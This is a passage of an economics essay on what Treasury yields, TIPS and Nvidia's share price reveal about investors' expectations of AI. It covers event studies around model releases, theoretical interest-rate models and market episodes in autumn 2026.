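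Andrews and Farboodi's checks mostly support the direction of their main result. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4, and a bank failure can easily push yields down. To test whether a few such dates explained the result, they re-ran the analysis leaving out every possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell around the remaining releases in every case, though without some pairs and trios the fall was no longer significant. The fall also remained after they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. They then drew the placebo dates only from days when markets had other reasons to move, such as days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences. The fall was still significant at long maturities.

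The pattern also appeared separately in 2023, 2024 and 2025. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary split of the sample, because the first version of the paper focused on 2023 and 2024, and seven of the 2025 releases came after that version was published.

Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS helps to narrow down what changed. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS maturing on the same day would both be worthless after extinction or in a world of limitless abundance. If a release only made those outcomes seem less likely, the two prices should rise in the same proportion. But at maturities of about nine years or more, ordinary Treasuries gained more, though the difference is only marginally significant. Long-run expected inflation may therefore have fallen as well.

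Around both groups of releases, the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the AI companies, stayed close to their placebo averages apart from short spells early in the window. But shares are so volatile that the test could miss a sizeable effect, even for Nvidia, which might be expected to respond more than any bond. If Nvidia's price moves 3% on a typical day, chance alone would produce a change of around 4% over 61 days, averaged across 30 releases, so a true gain of less than about 8% would be hard to detect. For the S&P 500, with a typical daily move of 1%, the limit is about 3%. The result therefore rules out a large jump in share prices after each release, but not a modest one.

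The combined size of the estimates is a reason for caution. If each of 30 releases lowered yields by ten basis points, together they would have lowered yields by three percentage points in three years. Yields did not fall over that period, so something else would have had to push them up by at least as much.

### Open and closed models

The four companies' flagship models were all closed, meaning that customers could use them only through the company that made them. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Björkegren added these open-weight models to the test. The sample has 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and several from Mistral and DeepSeek.

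Yields fell around closed releases, as before, but rose around open ones. By the end of a 31-day window, the thirty-year yield had fallen 18 basis points relative to its trend after a closed release (p = 0.01) and risen 13 after an open one (p = 0.06). The gap of 30 basis points between them had a p-value below 0.01. When both kinds of release were pooled, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. TIPS yields followed the same pattern at about half the size, which suggests that expected inflation moved too.

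The fall in yields after closed releases, and the difference between closed and open releases, held up in most of Björkegren's checks. The rise after open releases became hard to distinguish from the general trend when the sample covered only 2023 and 2024, when the window shrank to 11 days, and when the regression allowed for other news.

Investors reacting to AI progress itself should have treated open and closed releases similarly, because the underlying technology is much the same. Closed models tend to be more capable, and many open ones come from China, but Björkegren found that neither capability, distance from the best model at the time nor country of origin explained the difference. Open models might let many more companies build their own systems and borrow to do so, which would push yields up. Investors might also expect the gains from open models to go to different people. Björkegren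 accepts that AI may not be the cause, since release dates could coincide with other things that move markets, but this would explain the gap only if the timing of open releases differed systematically from that of closed ones.

Björkegren also split the releases by which way the Metaculus forecast moved and found no meaningful difference between the two groups, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. The mix of open and closed models could explain this. Forecasts moved in similar ways around both kinds of release, so each group contains both. If closed releases lower yields and open ones raise them, the two effects cancel within each group. Among closed models alone, releases that brought the forecast forward did lower yields more, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

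Cancellation has not been shown to be the whole explanation. Andrews and Farboodi ran their own extended test with 14 extra release dates from Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open. Yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, though the result was less statistically significant. But their extended list has about two closed releases for every open one, while Björkegren's is evenly split. The two papers' samples also end in different months and differ on several dates.

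All of these estimates are fragile because the releases are so close together. Björkegren's 47 windows of 31 days contain nearly 1,500 days, but the sample has only about 700 trading days, so a typical day lies inside two windows. Few days outside the windows remain for comparison, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the effects of overlapping releases add up. Taken literally, the estimates imply that closed releases lowered the thirty-year yield by about 4 percentage points in total and open releases raised it by about 3. A difference between the two kinds of release is much more believable than totals of that size.

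The direction of the effect matters to forecasters as much as its existence. In the simplest model, a fall in yields after closed releases could mean that investors expect less growth or a lower risk of extinction, but other models link falling yields to good news about growth. The right model also has to explain why yields rise after the release of similar technology that anyone can download.

### Whether AI news can explain the rise since 2020

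The studies so far measure the effect of a typical release. Christensen and Rudebusch instead estimated how much of the rise in the natural rate since 2020 took place around AI news. They used four bond-pricing models to remove risk premiums from yields and estimate, for each day, the real short-term rate investors expected five to ten years ahead. They then added up only the changes in three-day windows, from the day before each event to the day after.

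From its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, the natural rate rose by 96 to 147 basis points, depending on the model, and the average across models was 116. It fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in the windows around 26 AI release dates. Averaged across models, it rose by a total of 23 basis points around the 52 pieces of federal budget news, such as cost estimates for new laws and election results, and fell by 23 around Federal Reserve meetings. The rise around budget news is a fifth of the overall rise, and probably an upper estimate, because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately included many budget events. The natural rate must therefore have risen by roughly 140 basis points on days with none of these kinds of news, if we ignore the few days that fall into two categories.

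Christensen and Rudebusch use a three-day window, a tenth the length of the shorter window used by Andrews and Farboodi. They argue that investors with money at stake have strong reason to react quickly, and that a window of a month or more picks up unrelated news that controls may not fully remove. But a three-day window misses any fall that begins two weeks before a release. Their figures imply that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about 4 basis points per release, compared with more than 10 for some maturities in the longer windows. The two sets of results are compatible if much of the news leaks before a release.

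The statistical support is modest. The fall in the natural rate was significant at the 10% level in three of the four models, and at the 5% level in only one. The two papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they use nearly the same release dates and the same bond market. Björkegren's objection still applies with these dates and the shorter window, because this list of releases also contains only closed AI models.

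AI could still have helped to push rates up. An event study captures only the news that arrives on the chosen dates, so it would miss a gradual change in expectations. Christensen and Rudebusch point out that investors may learn about AI gradually, through company earnings calls, rumours and watching other people adopt it. They also note that the natural rate seems to have risen in many countries, and suggest global causes such as Asian exporters and oil producers holding fewer Western assets. But expectations of an AI boom would probably raise rates in many countries too, so the international pattern is not evidence against AI as a cause.

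### Three explanations for the yields of 2026

All three studies end before 2026, when long-term Treasury yields rose above their levels before the 2008 financial crisis. For 2026 there are market commentators' explanations and a few episodes, but no comparable test.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, arguing that investors see public debt growing out of control and want more compensation for holding it. In Brooks's view, companies are borrowing far less relative to what they save than they did in the technology boom of the early 2000s, whereas government borrowing is large by historical standards.

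Others blame the rise in yields on the technology companies' own borrowing. Campbell (2026) notes in *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed* that companies are increasingly paying for their AI projects with debt, which competes with long-dated Treasuries for investors' money. Yasmin (2026) reported for Reuters in late August, in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, that AI-related debt sales had passed $220 billion for the year, double the total for all of 2025. Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, told Reuters that such sales could equal half of the US government's sales of longer-term bonds by the end of the year.

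Manoukian also offered the third explanation, that bond investors may be anticipating faster productivity growth from AI investment. Yardeni (2026) takes a related view in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributing most of the earlier surge in yields to stronger nominal GDP growth than investors had expected.

The three explanations can all be partly right, but only the third requires bond investors to expect anything of AI. Under the second, AI companies must believe that their investments will be profitable, while Treasury buyers merely have more bonds to choose from. The explanations also have different implications for yields when confidence in AI suddenly drops.

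| Explanation | Why yields rose | If investors lose confidence in AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Government deficits | Investors want more compensation for lending to an indebted government | Little change in long yields, or a rise if weaker growth cuts tax revenue |
| Borrowing by technology companies | AI companies' bonds compete with Treasuries | Long yields fall as investors expect fewer new bonds |
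| Expected productivity growth | People expect to be richer and firms want to invest more | Yields fall, including real yields |

Autumn 2026 supplied two such losses of confidence, three weeks apart.

### The October scare and the November sell-off

The October episode began with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and has borrowed heavily to buy it. Phillips and Peck (2026) report in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that investors treat the company as an early warning for AI investments in general. On 14 October its shares fell by more than 17%. Its bonds due in 2032, sold at full price four months earlier, dropped below 78 cents on the dollar, according to 许's *科技股暴跌、美债避险交易卷土重来？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The article also describes how the sell-off spread to Asian chipmakers.

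On the same day, the government reported higher inflation than forecasters had expected. Traders at one point saw a better than even chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that month, which would normally push yields up. The next day, despite a second high inflation report, the ten-year yield fell 9 basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield fell 10 to 5.43%. Yardeni concluded that investors expected slower growth because they had begun to doubt that the AI investment boom could last. Yardeni cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI data centre operators need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion.

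EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield fell 15 basis points over the whole week, from 5.24% to 5.09%. The yield was still only 5.11% on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Diverge as Investors Weigh AI Funding Risks* (2026). Bank of America analysts cited by 许 saw the same pattern on 8 October, when reports that OpenAI's revenue guidance was about $20 billion below expectations pushed technology shares down and yields back from their morning highs.

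Both AI explanations fit the fall in yields, but it could have happened without either. Investors often buy Treasuries when shares drop, whatever caused the drop. EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that trend-following funds cut their bets on higher yields that week. To close such a bet, a fund has to buy, which lowers yields even if nobody has changed their mind about growth.

The second episode followed the midterm elections of early November, when shares in AI companies fell because investors feared stricter rules and slower permits for data centres. Brooks called it a perfect natural experiment. Two-year and ten-year yields fell during the week, but the 10y10y forward, which is the yearly rate that current prices imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years, did not. If the ten-year yield were 5.1% and the twenty-year yield 5.5%, the forward rate would be about 5.9%, since the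 second decade has to bring the average up to 5.5%. Brooks argues that if the AI boom had been driving up long-term yields, the forward rate should have fallen too.

Brooks also looked at how the two-year yield reacted to the employment report of 6 November. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, while forecasters had expected 70,000. The yield rose by five basis points, more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. Brooks reasons that if investors had thought growth depended on AI, they would have reacted less to good employment news in a week when AI was in trouble.

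On 15 October the thirty-year yield fell by 10 basis points and the ten-year by 9, so by the same calculation the implied rate for the twenty years starting in 2036 fell by roughly 10.5 basis points. Distant rates fell in October but held steady in November, so the two episodes support opposite conclusions on Brooks's test.

Neither week isolates the effect of AI news. The elections may have changed what investors expected of taxes and spending as well as of AI rules, and a strong employment report came out the same week. October's high inflation figures make the fall in yields more striking, but the presence of trend-following funds makes it less so. Yields typically move six basis points a day, so they change by about 13 in either direction in an ordinary week. October's fall of 15 is barely larger, and a distant rate that stays flat for a week could easily conceal an AI effect of ten basis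 points. One or two dates therefore provide little evidence, which is the reason for collecting 30.

Yields fell around closed model releases, when AI seemed to be improving faster. If the October fall also came from AI, it came from a different kind of news, which made AI investment seem likely to earn less. Investors learnt in mid-October that a company which rents out computing power might not repay its debts, and that revenue might not cover the cost of building data centres. They did not learn that AI models were less capable than they had thought, so they could sharply revise their view of whether AI spending will be profitable while keeping the same AI timeline. Anyone who extends these tests to 2026 should therefore record, before looking at yields, whether each piece of news concerned what AI can do or what it earns.

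## Choosing a model before interpreting interest rates

Long-term yields fell around the flagship releases of closed AI models. Which belief about AI that fall reflects depends on who buys bonds and what those buyers expect to happen to themselves. Economic models proposed since 2025 differ even on whether expecting advanced AI raises or lowers interest rates. In one, the prospect of AI that can do most human work raises one-year rates above 16%, while in another, much the same prospect lowers the safe rate to near zero. AI could also raise real yields and lower expected inflation by similar amounts, leaving the yield on an ordinary Treasury almost unchanged.

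### One household for the whole economy

The savings formula treats the economy as a single household that shares in everything produced. Andrews and Farboodi used a version of it to convert the fall in yields into beliefs, working from the real rates that TIPS prices imply for loans that start in ten years and last one to ten years. In their model, a change in expected growth, or in the yearly chance of extinction or near-unlimited abundance, moves all these rates equally. A change in uncertainty about growth moves the rates on longer loans more.

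Around the average release, all the rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points relative to ordinary dates, and only 1.3% of the placebo sets showed a bigger fall. Rates on longer loans moved no differently from those on shorter ones, so uncertainty explains little of the fall. If *γ* is 2, investors must have lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points per release, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or done some of each. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* gave the pessimistic interpretation that investors may doubt AI will do much for living standards.

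These changes are hard to believe when added up across 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, most of an ordinary 2% growth rate, during three years of rapid AI progress. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher. Even if that chance applied only to the last 20 years of a thirty-year bond, it would have added nearly 2 points to the yield, but the bond's entire real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and turn to models in which people's gains differ.

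### A race to own capital

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how households would behave if they expected to lose their wages to AI. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives and by 30% a year afterwards. AI then does all the work that people did, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of those wages depends on how much capital it owns, relative to other households, when AI arrives. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital gets a 10% larger share.

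Owning capital therefore brings an ordinary return plus a claim on future wages. Bonds bring only interest, because Maresca assumes they do not count towards a household's share. If bonds paid no more than the ordinary return on capital, every household would want to borrow to buy capital, and none would want to lend. The interest rate has to rise until such borrowing stops being attractive.

A small chance of AI is enough to cause a large rise in interest rates, because all future wages together are worth far more than the capital that exists today. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will arrive next year, and that each $100 of capital would then bring AI earnings worth $700. The chance of those earnings is worth $7 for that year alone. A household that can earn 3% on capital on top of this will not lend for less than about 10%.

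Maresca took the probability of AI arriving in each year from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus.

| Interest rate in the first year | Cotra, no race | Cotra, race | Metaculus, no race | Metaculus, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | 3.05% | 9.85% | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Thirty-year | 7.21% | 12.22% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

The Metaculus forecasts put more of the probability in the next few years, so the one-year rate rises most under them. In the columns without a race, wealth has no effect on who receives AI's earnings, and the model reduces to the version without extinction of the one used by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. In that case, households spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich. In the race, they save around 80% of output, but none gains on the others because they all do it.

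Maresca calls the saving rate extreme and expects borrowing limits and differences in belief to moderate it. The forecasts also come from people who follow AI closely, whereas in the model every household believes them. Yields today are far below 12%, so bond investors either have later timelines or do not expect a race of this kind.

The race also changes the chance of AI that a given yield implies. Under the savings formula, the current gap of 0.9 to 1.9 points between the ten-year real yield and its baseline implies a yearly chance of roughly 1 to 2%. With the illustrative $700 claim, a 1% chance adds 7 points to the yield, so the same gap would imply a yearly chance of only 0.1 to 0.3%.

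### Savers who cannot buy the winning assets

Maresca's second paper, from April 2026, reaches the opposite result. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium (the risk premium on shares) rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when firms adopt AI very quickly.

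In this model, some people live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets such as shares. AI makes those assets more valuable and labour less so. These workers then save more, and they can put their savings only into safe assets. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes a passage that describes the extra saving as "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power".

Applying the savings formula to one household at a time shows why fast national growth can leave interest rates low. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, a worker who expects to consume 1% less each year will lend at a zero interest rate, even if the economy is growing by 11%, because the growth goes to other people. Shareholders could borrow at that rate to buy more shares, which would push the rate back up, but the huge equity premium means that they find the risk too great to do so on the scale required.

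In both papers, people save more because they expect to lose their wages. In the 2025 paper, all households are alike and can buy capital, so bonds compete with an asset that everyone wants. In the 2026 paper, many savers can buy only safe assets, so their extra savings go into bonds and push the rate down. The 2026 model also has a much smaller jump in growth. Maresca describes the two models as bracketing the range of theoretical possibilities.

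Which paper is closer to the truth depends on whether the investors whose trades set Treasury yields also own shares. Pension funds hold both Treasuries and shares on behalf of the same workers, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that American households now have more of their wealth in shares than a few decades ago. This overlap in ownership makes a near-zero rate less likely. But a worker with a modest pension fund could still lose far more in wages than the fund's shares would gain.

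The 2026 model can also explain why yields fell after releases of closed AI models and, less reliably, rose after releases of open ones. The single-household reading has trouble explaining this pattern. If anyone can download an AI model, its benefits should spread beyond the shareholders of a few companies, and workers would have less reason to save against a fall in pay.

### An investment boom followed by cheap money

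Wealthy people save a larger share of their income than others. If AI makes the owners of capital richer, their extra savings may push down safe interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi give this "savings glut" as another reason good news about AI might lower yields, and cite work by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero. But in the July 2026 version of Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, rates fall only after rising.

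In Caballero's model, workers spend everything they earn and capital owners enjoy wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled, the interest rate is

*R* = *ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

where *ρ* is the owners' impatience, *W* their wealth and *θ* the strength of their desire for wealth. If *ρ* is 4% and *θW* is 1, the rate is 2%. If wealth triples, the rate falls to 1%.

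An economy with little AI capital reaches this richer state only if investors first overestimate what that capital will earn. They then bid up its price, firms build more of it, and owners cut their spending to fund the investment. The demand for funds raises the real interest rate throughout this period. Eventually investors learn that returns are lower than they had hoped. If firms have built enough by then, share prices fall but the AI capital remains, and the economy settles with higher wages and a lower interest rate. If investors learn too soon, the boom fades and the economy returns to where it began.

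A forecaster who accepts this model should expect real rates for the next few years to rise with the data-centre boom, and the rates implied for the 2040s to fall. A thirty-year yield averages these near and distant rates, so it might not move. Forecasters who look only at the boom expect a higher natural rate. According to a Reuters column, the Institute of International Finance and Barclays both argue that firms' demand for capital will raise the natural rate.

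### Government debt that becomes safer

The savings models treat Treasuries as perfectly safe. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors have become less willing to pay extra for the safety of US government debt, and that bad news about the budget now makes them sell it. If so, part of a Treasury yield compensates investors for fiscal risk, and AI could lower yields by reducing that risk.

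In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron work out how large the effect could be. Investors in government debt depend on future tax revenue exceeding future spending. Revenue rises with the size of the economy, but Medicare spending depends mostly on how many people turn 65, and Congress sets much other spending each year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue would be $572 billion lower and mandatory spending only $43 billion lower.

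Kung, Lustig and Paron run this in reverse over 30 years and estimate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Their estimate assumes that real interest rates rise almost one for one with growth, as the savings argument suggests. Without that rise the gain would be $2.5 trillion, so the savings effect cancels about half of the fiscal effect.

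Their post on the work gives two figures for how far yields would fall, 70 and 101 basis points. A 4% rise in price implies a fall of 70 basis points if the average bond has a little under six years to run, which is close to the actual average for US debt. A fall of 101 would require an average of four years. The post also gives two values, 1.07 and 1.53, for the percentage rise in revenue when the economy grows by 1%. Its figures of $572 billion and $43 billion imply a deficit $529 billion larger, but it puts the increase at $388 billion. The post seems to mix two versions of the calculation, so the $1.3 trillion is best treated as a rough estimate.

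Around the 17 releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days. If yields fall 70 basis points for each 0.1-point rise in expected growth, investors raised their growth forecast by about 0.013 points per release. The single-household model, applied to the later sample of 30 releases, implies that they lowered it by 0.049 points.

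The evidence on fiscal risk is mixed. The bond manager PIMCO estimates that falling risk premiums account for about half of the drop in yields around model releases, which fits Kung, Lustig and Paron's explanation. But if government debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year yields fell. Treasury yields should also have fallen more than company bond yields, but the gap between them narrowed slightly around releases that brought forecasts forward. However, AI news may also have changed how risky the companies looked.

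Bondholders would also have to believe that the government will keep the money. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 soon used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could reduce the US deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the saving (Bove, 2026). In the Budget Lab at Yale's modelling, debt stops rising as a share of the economy only if growth is strong and there is no mass unemployment (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). Bond prices may already reflect some of the benefit, since the CBO's baseline includes 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth from AI (KfW, 2026).

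### Barr, Warsh and the price of goods

Officials at the Federal Reserve also disagree about AI and interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor, argues that higher productivity raises the natural rate, and has modestly raised his long-term estimate of it for that reason. Christensen and Rudebusch contrast this argument with the views of Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, and Stephen Miran, whom President Trump appointed to its board. Warsh and Miran hold that AI will cut production costs and so push down inflation, however strong demand is. Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary".

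Barr's claim is about the real rate and Warsh's is mainly about inflation, so both could be right. If AI raised the ten-year real yield by half a point and lowered compensation for inflation by the same amount, the ordinary Treasury yield would not move, and anyone who looked only at that yield would miss both changes.

They disagree more directly over whether the Fed should cut rates early. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, accepts that AI could reduce costs but rejects the case for rate cuts. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argues in Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) that the answer depends on whether people expect the boom. An unexpected boom raises output before spending, so inflation falls. But if people expect the boom, they spend the gains in advance, and the Fed may need higher rates. Warsh himself expects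 AI investment to raise measured prices over the next year, and Blockworks reports that he voted in July to leave rates unchanged.

Inflation compensation partly supports Warsh's view. Andrews and Farboodi found that around releases that brought forecasts forward, it rose slightly at short maturities, though not significantly, and fell at the longest ones. That fits a boom that raises prices first and lowers them later. But inflation compensation also fell at every maturity around the disappointing releases, when news of slower AI progress should have raised it.

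The Fed's own beliefs about AI make short-term yields harder to interpret. If investors expected Warsh to cut rates because of AI, short-term yields would fall even if they themselves expected nothing from AI.

### Four scenarios for 2040

The *Annual Economic Report* produces both rising and falling interest rates from a single model. The model has two kinds of household, owners and workers, and firms that automate more tasks only when they expect enough customers. Under business as usual, growth stays at 2% and the natural rate does not change. If AI gives a limited boost to productivity, or if it becomes able to improve itself and growth accelerates, capital earns more and the natural rate is higher in 2040 than today.

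In the fourth scenario, which BIS calls a demand bottleneck, displaced workers stop spending. Firms expect their market to shrink and stop automating. The natural rate rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A rising natural rate in the next few years would therefore fit three of the four scenarios, including one in which AI stalls.

BIS plots interest rates in 2040 on a scale that ends at 2%, so even accelerating growth has a modest effect on rates by then. Its growth chart ends at 5%, in 2060, far below the 30% that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish considered.

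### What each model predicts

The low yields of recent years are weaker evidence against expected growth than the savings formula suggests, because in Maresca's 2026 model investors could expect 11% growth and still accept a safe rate near zero. They remain good evidence that extinction is not widely expected, because the savings argument about extinction does not depend on who receives the gains.

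The table gives each mechanism's prediction when investors learn that powerful AI will arrive sooner than they expected. The last row comes from the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), in which investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI.

| Mechanism | Safe yields | Inflation compensation | Share prices | Observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
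| Everyone expects to be richer | Up | No clear change | Unclear, as profits and required returns both rise | Households save less as real yields rise |
| People fear extinction | Up | No clear change | Down | Shares and long bonds fall together, with no bad news about profits or inflation |
| Race to own capital | Up sharply, including short maturities | No clear change | Up | Households save more even as real yields rise |
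| Investment boom, then more saving by the rich | Up at first, lower later | Up at first | Up, then partly down | Near-term real rates rise while those implied for distant years fall |
| Workers cannot buy risky assets | Slightly down | No clear change | Unclear, as profits and required returns both rise | People without shares save more and put the money in safe assets |
| Government debt becomes safer | Treasury yields down | Down | Up | Insurance against US default gets cheaper, and Treasury yields fall further than those on top-rated company bonds |
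| Cheaper production | Ordinary yields down, real yields steady or up | Down | Up if firms keep some of the savings | Ordinary Treasury yields fall while TIPS yields do not |
| Demand bottleneck | Up at first, lower later | Down in the end | Down in the end | Consumer spending weakens before investment does |
| Shares as insurance against AI | Down if people fear a loss of income | No clear change | AI shares up | AI shares and Treasuries both rise on news that is bad for workers |

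## Reading company valuations and capital spending

Unlike a government bond, shares in the chip company Nvidia are hard to buy without an opinion about AI. Nvidia reported that data centres supplied $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, so its share price depends on how many AI chips people expect it to sell, and at what profit. The executives who buy those chips also act on their expectations, by committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres that will pay off only if customers want far more AI than they use now.

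### Working backwards from Nvidia's price

The formula that values a share also works for a whole company, if shareholders eventually receive all of its profit. The company's value *V* equals next year's profit *E* divided by the required return *r* minus the growth rate *g*. Rearranging gives the growth that would justify the current price:

*g* = *r* − *E*/*V*

Nvidia's net income in its latest quarter was $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would make $261 billion, a cautious guess at next year's profit because quarterly profit has roughly doubled in a year. On 4 December the shares fell 9% during trading, which left the company worth $3.30 trillion, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026). The estimated profit is 7.9% of that value. Investors who require a return of 10% a year must therefore expect profits to grow by 2.1% a year for ever, about the rate of inflation. Investors who require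 12% must expect 4.1%.

Nvidia's market value has changed a lot this autumn. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) put it at close to $6 trillion on 6 October. The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026) gives $4.93 trillion for 30 October. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, reports a closing price of $125.53 a share on 20 November, which implies a market value of about $3.0 trillion. 卢 (2026), in *英伟达市值一夜蒸发7900亿元*, gives $3.66 trillion for 2 December. The table uses the same profit of $261 billion for every date, so only the market value changes.

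| Date in 2026 | Market value | Implied growth if *r* is 8% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | About $6.0 trillion | 3.6% | 5.6% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| 30 October | $4.93 trillion | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| 20 November | About $3.0 trillion | −0.6% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 December | $3.66 trillion | 0.9% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| 4 December, during trading | $3.30 trillion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 7.1% |

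Nvidia lost about half its value between 6 October and 20 November, which lowers the growth implied by its price by just over four percentage points. Raising the assumed return from 8% to 12% raises implied growth by four points, and reasonable estimates of the return differ by more than that. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that investors in AI require 15% a year after inflation, and cite a range of 10 to 25% from the fund manager Vanguard. Across that range, Nvidia's price in early December implies growth of 2 to 17% a year after inflation.

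Shareholders don't receive all of a company's profit. In the latest quarter Nvidia returned $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks, or 43% of its net income. If it always returned 43%, shareholders would receive 3.4% of the company's value each year, and a 10% return would require growth of 6.6% instead of 2.1%. Some of that growth would come from investing the profit that Nvidia kept.

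Few people expect Nvidia to grow at one steady rate. Suppose investors require a 12% return and expect profits of $261 billion next year, $392 billion the year after, $522 billion in each of the following three years and $371 billion a year from then on. They would pay $3.30 trillion for the company, the same as investors who required the same return but expected profits to start at $261 billion and grow 4.1% every year. The first group expects an AI boom that ends in the early 2030s and the second expects a long, slow expansion, but nobody could tell from the share price alone which of the two investors expected.

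Hardly any of the news that moved Nvidia's share price this autumn concerned what AI can do. *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the shares, already hit by the sell-off after the midterm elections, fell again the following Monday, when the company announced an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive. The 14% fall on 20 November followed a Reuters report that staff at the US financial regulator were examining potential accounting issues. Such inquiries often end without action, but while one is open, investors may doubt the profit figure as well as demand a higher return. In the same month, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of powerful AI earlier.

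### From profits to a timeline

Even a reliable estimate of expected profits would not give a timeline for very capable AI, because such AI could arrive without enriching the companies whose shares people hold.

Competition is the most ordinary reason Nvidia's profits could shrink even if the world used far more AI computing than it does now. Nvidia keeps 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net income. If rivals forced that down to 28 cents, Nvidia would have to double its sales to justify the same share price. Some of its rivals are also its customers. According to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon has agreed to provide two gigawatts of computing capacity on its own Trainium chips to OpenAI and five to Anthropic. Alphabet has also signed contracts to supply its own chips.

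Cheap open models put similar pressure on companies that sell access to closed ones. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download, and its shares rose 1.45% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Amazon rents out computing power, so it can earn money from people who run a model it gives away. A company that depends on selling access to its own model doesn't have this other source of income. The same technical advance could therefore raise one AI company's share price and lower another's.

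Governments might also take much of the profit through heavy taxes or nationalisation. The formula can include this as a yearly chance *s* that shareholders lose everything, which is roughly the same as adding *s* to the required return. If *s* is 2% and investors otherwise require 10%, Nvidia's December price implies growth of about 4% a year for as long as shareholders keep the company, instead of 2%. Extinction risk works the same way, because nobody would be left to receive the dividends. People who expect the most powerful AI may well think both outcomes more likely, so a stronger belief in transformative AI could lower AI share prices.

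A broad share index combines the gains of AI companies with the losses of the firms they displace. Suppose AI companies make up 35% of an index and rise by 30%, while the other companies fall by 16% because AI undercuts what they sell. The index would barely move, although investors had revalued almost every company because of AI. This is another reason not to infer much from the S&P 500's flat response to model releases.

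### Shares as insurance against AI

Fear of AI can raise the price of AI shares as well as lower it. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models a household that thinks AI might take away much of its income. The household can't buy much of the capital that would gain, because founders and early investors hold it, but it can buy listed AI shares, which would pay more when it most needed money. It is therefore willing to pay a high price for them and accept a low expected return, just as people buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back.

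The economy in Chen's main example grows by 2% a year. Each year there is a small chance of what Chen calls a singularity, a sudden leap in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption then falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its previous level. With *γ* at 4, an extra dollar becomes 0.75^−4, or about 3.2, times as valuable to the household. Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the event and 32% of a total that is 50% larger afterwards, so their dividends rise 3.2-fold. Other companies' dividends rise only 1.2-fold. The AI companies' dividends are therefore worth about ten times as much to the household after the event as before it, and other companies' dividends about four times as much.

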